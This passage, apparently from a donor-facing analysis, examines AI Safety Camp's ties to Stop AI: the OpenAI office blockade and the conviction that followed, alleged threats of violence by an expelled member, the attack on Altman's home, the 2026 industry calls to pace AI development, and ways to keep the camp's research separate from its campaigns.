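On February 22, 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a jury later convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of four offences, including trespassing and interfering with a business. The district attorney said the jury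 had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety to achieve their ends.

Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of the group's lead organisers, had planned to rely on the necessity defence, the claim that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 members attended her press conference before the trial, and that no other news outlet was there. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury was not persuaded, but the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, according to her lawyer. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and had to stay at least 20 yards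 from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on August 14, 2026. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta To* reports that her supporters described this as the first imprisonment over a protest against AI.

Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025 to demand a meeting with Dario Amodei, who never responded. In December he went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. It isn't clear whether he was acting for Stop AI, a loose group that can't easily control who represents it. Morgan reported that he had left in August 2025 after internal disputes, and the group has since said that it removed him that year. Yet Gazetteer SF found him with the group outside City Hall in 2026 and described him as currently affiliated with it.

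#### Kirchner's disappearance

The most serious concern about violence involves Kirchner. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI said that he had renounced nonviolence and had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. According to City Journal, the group also said that he wanted the money for a weapon and that others feared he would use it against employees of AI companies.

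The member he allegedly attacked was Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected as its leader on October 28, 2025. Hall goes by Yakko and presumably led the camp's project.

Stop AI expelled Kirchner and contacted the police and several AI companies. On Friday, November 21, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. According to a *Wired* report quoted in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025), an internal OpenAI message claimed that Kirchner had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Someone had also called the police about a man making threats near an OpenAI office. Goldman identifies the man as Kirchner, but City Journal, which is hostile to the group, wrote that this was unclear. Kirchner disappeared, and as of the 2026 trial nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, so his own account is missing.

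#### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and says he never posted there again.

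Goldman quotes two outside observers who disagree about how much such groups are to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the groups, thinks constant talk of extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology, and says ignoring their concerns can fuel resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising is even more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt and Sizemore could both be right, since the same warning might lead a hundred people to protest lawfully and one towards an attack. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

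#### What this means for the camp

The camp's records show three connections with Stop AI. One of Stop AI's founders was a camp alumnus, Ellen told donors that he was helping to start the group among other projects to slow AI, and the camp listed projects for it in two editions. The records don't show that any camp team took part in a blockade, that the organisers knew of a threat from Kirchner, or that the camp had any contact with Moreno-Gama.

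Applications for Yakko's project closed on November 23, 2025, two days after OpenAI locked down its offices. Anyone who applied at the start of the month was offering to help a group that looked very different by the deadline.

Stop AI deserves credit for expelling Kirchner and warning the police and the companies, and nobody should judge its other members by his alleged actions. The blockade is a better reason to question the project, because the group planned it and carried it out more than eight months before the camp's announcement. Yakko's proposal sought people to mobilise others for "nonviolent resistance", which can mean marching lawfully or chaining a door shut. A volunteer convicted of chaining a door shut can lose a job or a visa. The organisers may have agreed limits with Yakko in private, but the public summary mentions none. They should have required a written promise that nobody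 on the team would have to break the law, and a warning about the group's arrests next to the listing.

### How far opinion moved in 2026

By the summer of 2026, slowing AI was no longer a fringe aim. More than 1,000 AI company employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which NDTV describes as a warning that AI's capabilities could outpace researchers' ability to understand or control them. The letter is also evidence against Elmore's fear that people who join the companies stop speaking up.

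Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on September 12, called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for the others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Letting evaluators in was the only firm promise, and it doesn't oblige either company to slow down.

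None of this amounts to support for what Stop AI wants, as a comparison of the demands makes clear.

| Demand | What happens to frontier AI | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing (Amodei) | Development continues at a rate that companies and governments coordinate | There is no halt to end |
| Conditional pause (the July march) | Every major company stops, provided the others do too | Companies would have to agree on this |
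| Indefinite pause (Elmore) | Nobody trains systems much more powerful than today's | When people know it is safe to continue |
| Permanent ban (Stop AI) | Nobody may build superintelligence | Never |

Elmore's position is closer to a ban than the word "pause" suggests. She told The Inside View that if 50 years of research made no progress, the world should probably stop for good. But she would drop her campaign if someone solved the safety problem, whereas a permanent ban would stay in place even then.

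The shift weakens Barnett's worry about reputation for projects that favor a slower pace. A volunteer asking a politician to support a slowdown can now cite Amodei, which was impossible when Barnett wrote. But a small team adds little by repeating what company heads already say, and could add a lot by working out how to check whether a company has slowed down. The shift doesn't help teams seeking a permanent ban, who still have to persuade people on their own.

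### Keeping research and campaigns apart

The camp already uses three safeguards against confusion between its two kinds of work. A fourth would be to move the campaigns into a separate organisation.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate streams | A campaigner doesn't decide which technical research gets in | Both streams share the camp's name |
| Clear labels | Applicants can see what kind of project they are joining | A label doesn't show how disputed a claim is |
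| Earmarked donations | Donors can support one kind of work | Organisers can move other money to make up for it |
| Separate organisations | Each has its own staff, rules and donors | It costs more, and outsiders may still confuse them |

Separate streams protect the research more than its reputation. A researcher can get a project accepted without satisfying Ellen, but an employer who reads "AI Safety Camp" on a CV won't distinguish between the streams.

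Labelling projects is the easiest safeguard. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) puts the Stop/Pause projects under their own heading, so nobody should mistake the PauseAI growth project for interpretability research. However, "Stop/Pause" covers both a survey experiment and recruitment for civil disobedience. Also labelling each project as research or advocacy would give applicants more information and take the organisers a few minutes.

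Earmarking would suit someone like Chen, who likes the camp but not its campaigns. But AI Safety Camp only accepts earmarks on gifts of at least $5,000, and Chen gave $1,000. Even an earmarked gift can free up other money for campaigns. Suppose the organisers have $20,000 of unrestricted money and plan to split it equally between research and campaigns. If a donor gives $5,000 for research only, the organisers can move $5,000 of the unrestricted money from research to campaigns. Research still gets $10,000, and campaigns get $15,000. The camp could do little of this with the money from that donation page, because only $5,000 of the $20,000 raised there was unrestricted.

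A separate organisation offers the most protection. Elmore told The Inside View that people at other organisations had privately asked her to hold back, because her confrontations with AI companies might damage relationships they needed. If she had worked for one of those organisations, it could have insisted. Because she ran her own group, she could ignore the request, and they could truthfully say that she didn't speak for them. But after the attack on Altman's home, Goldman's headline grouped PauseAI with Stop AI, whose founders PauseAI had expelled long before.

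Splitting the camp in two would also be a lot of work for two organisers, and researchers in one stream might lose the chance to tell campaigners in the other that a video script is wrong. A more limited split makes better sense. The camp could keep its studies of campaigns and its lawful advocacy, with clearer labels, and leave recruitment for civil disobedience to the groups that practise it. Stop AI would then have to find its own volunteers and explain the legal risks to them.
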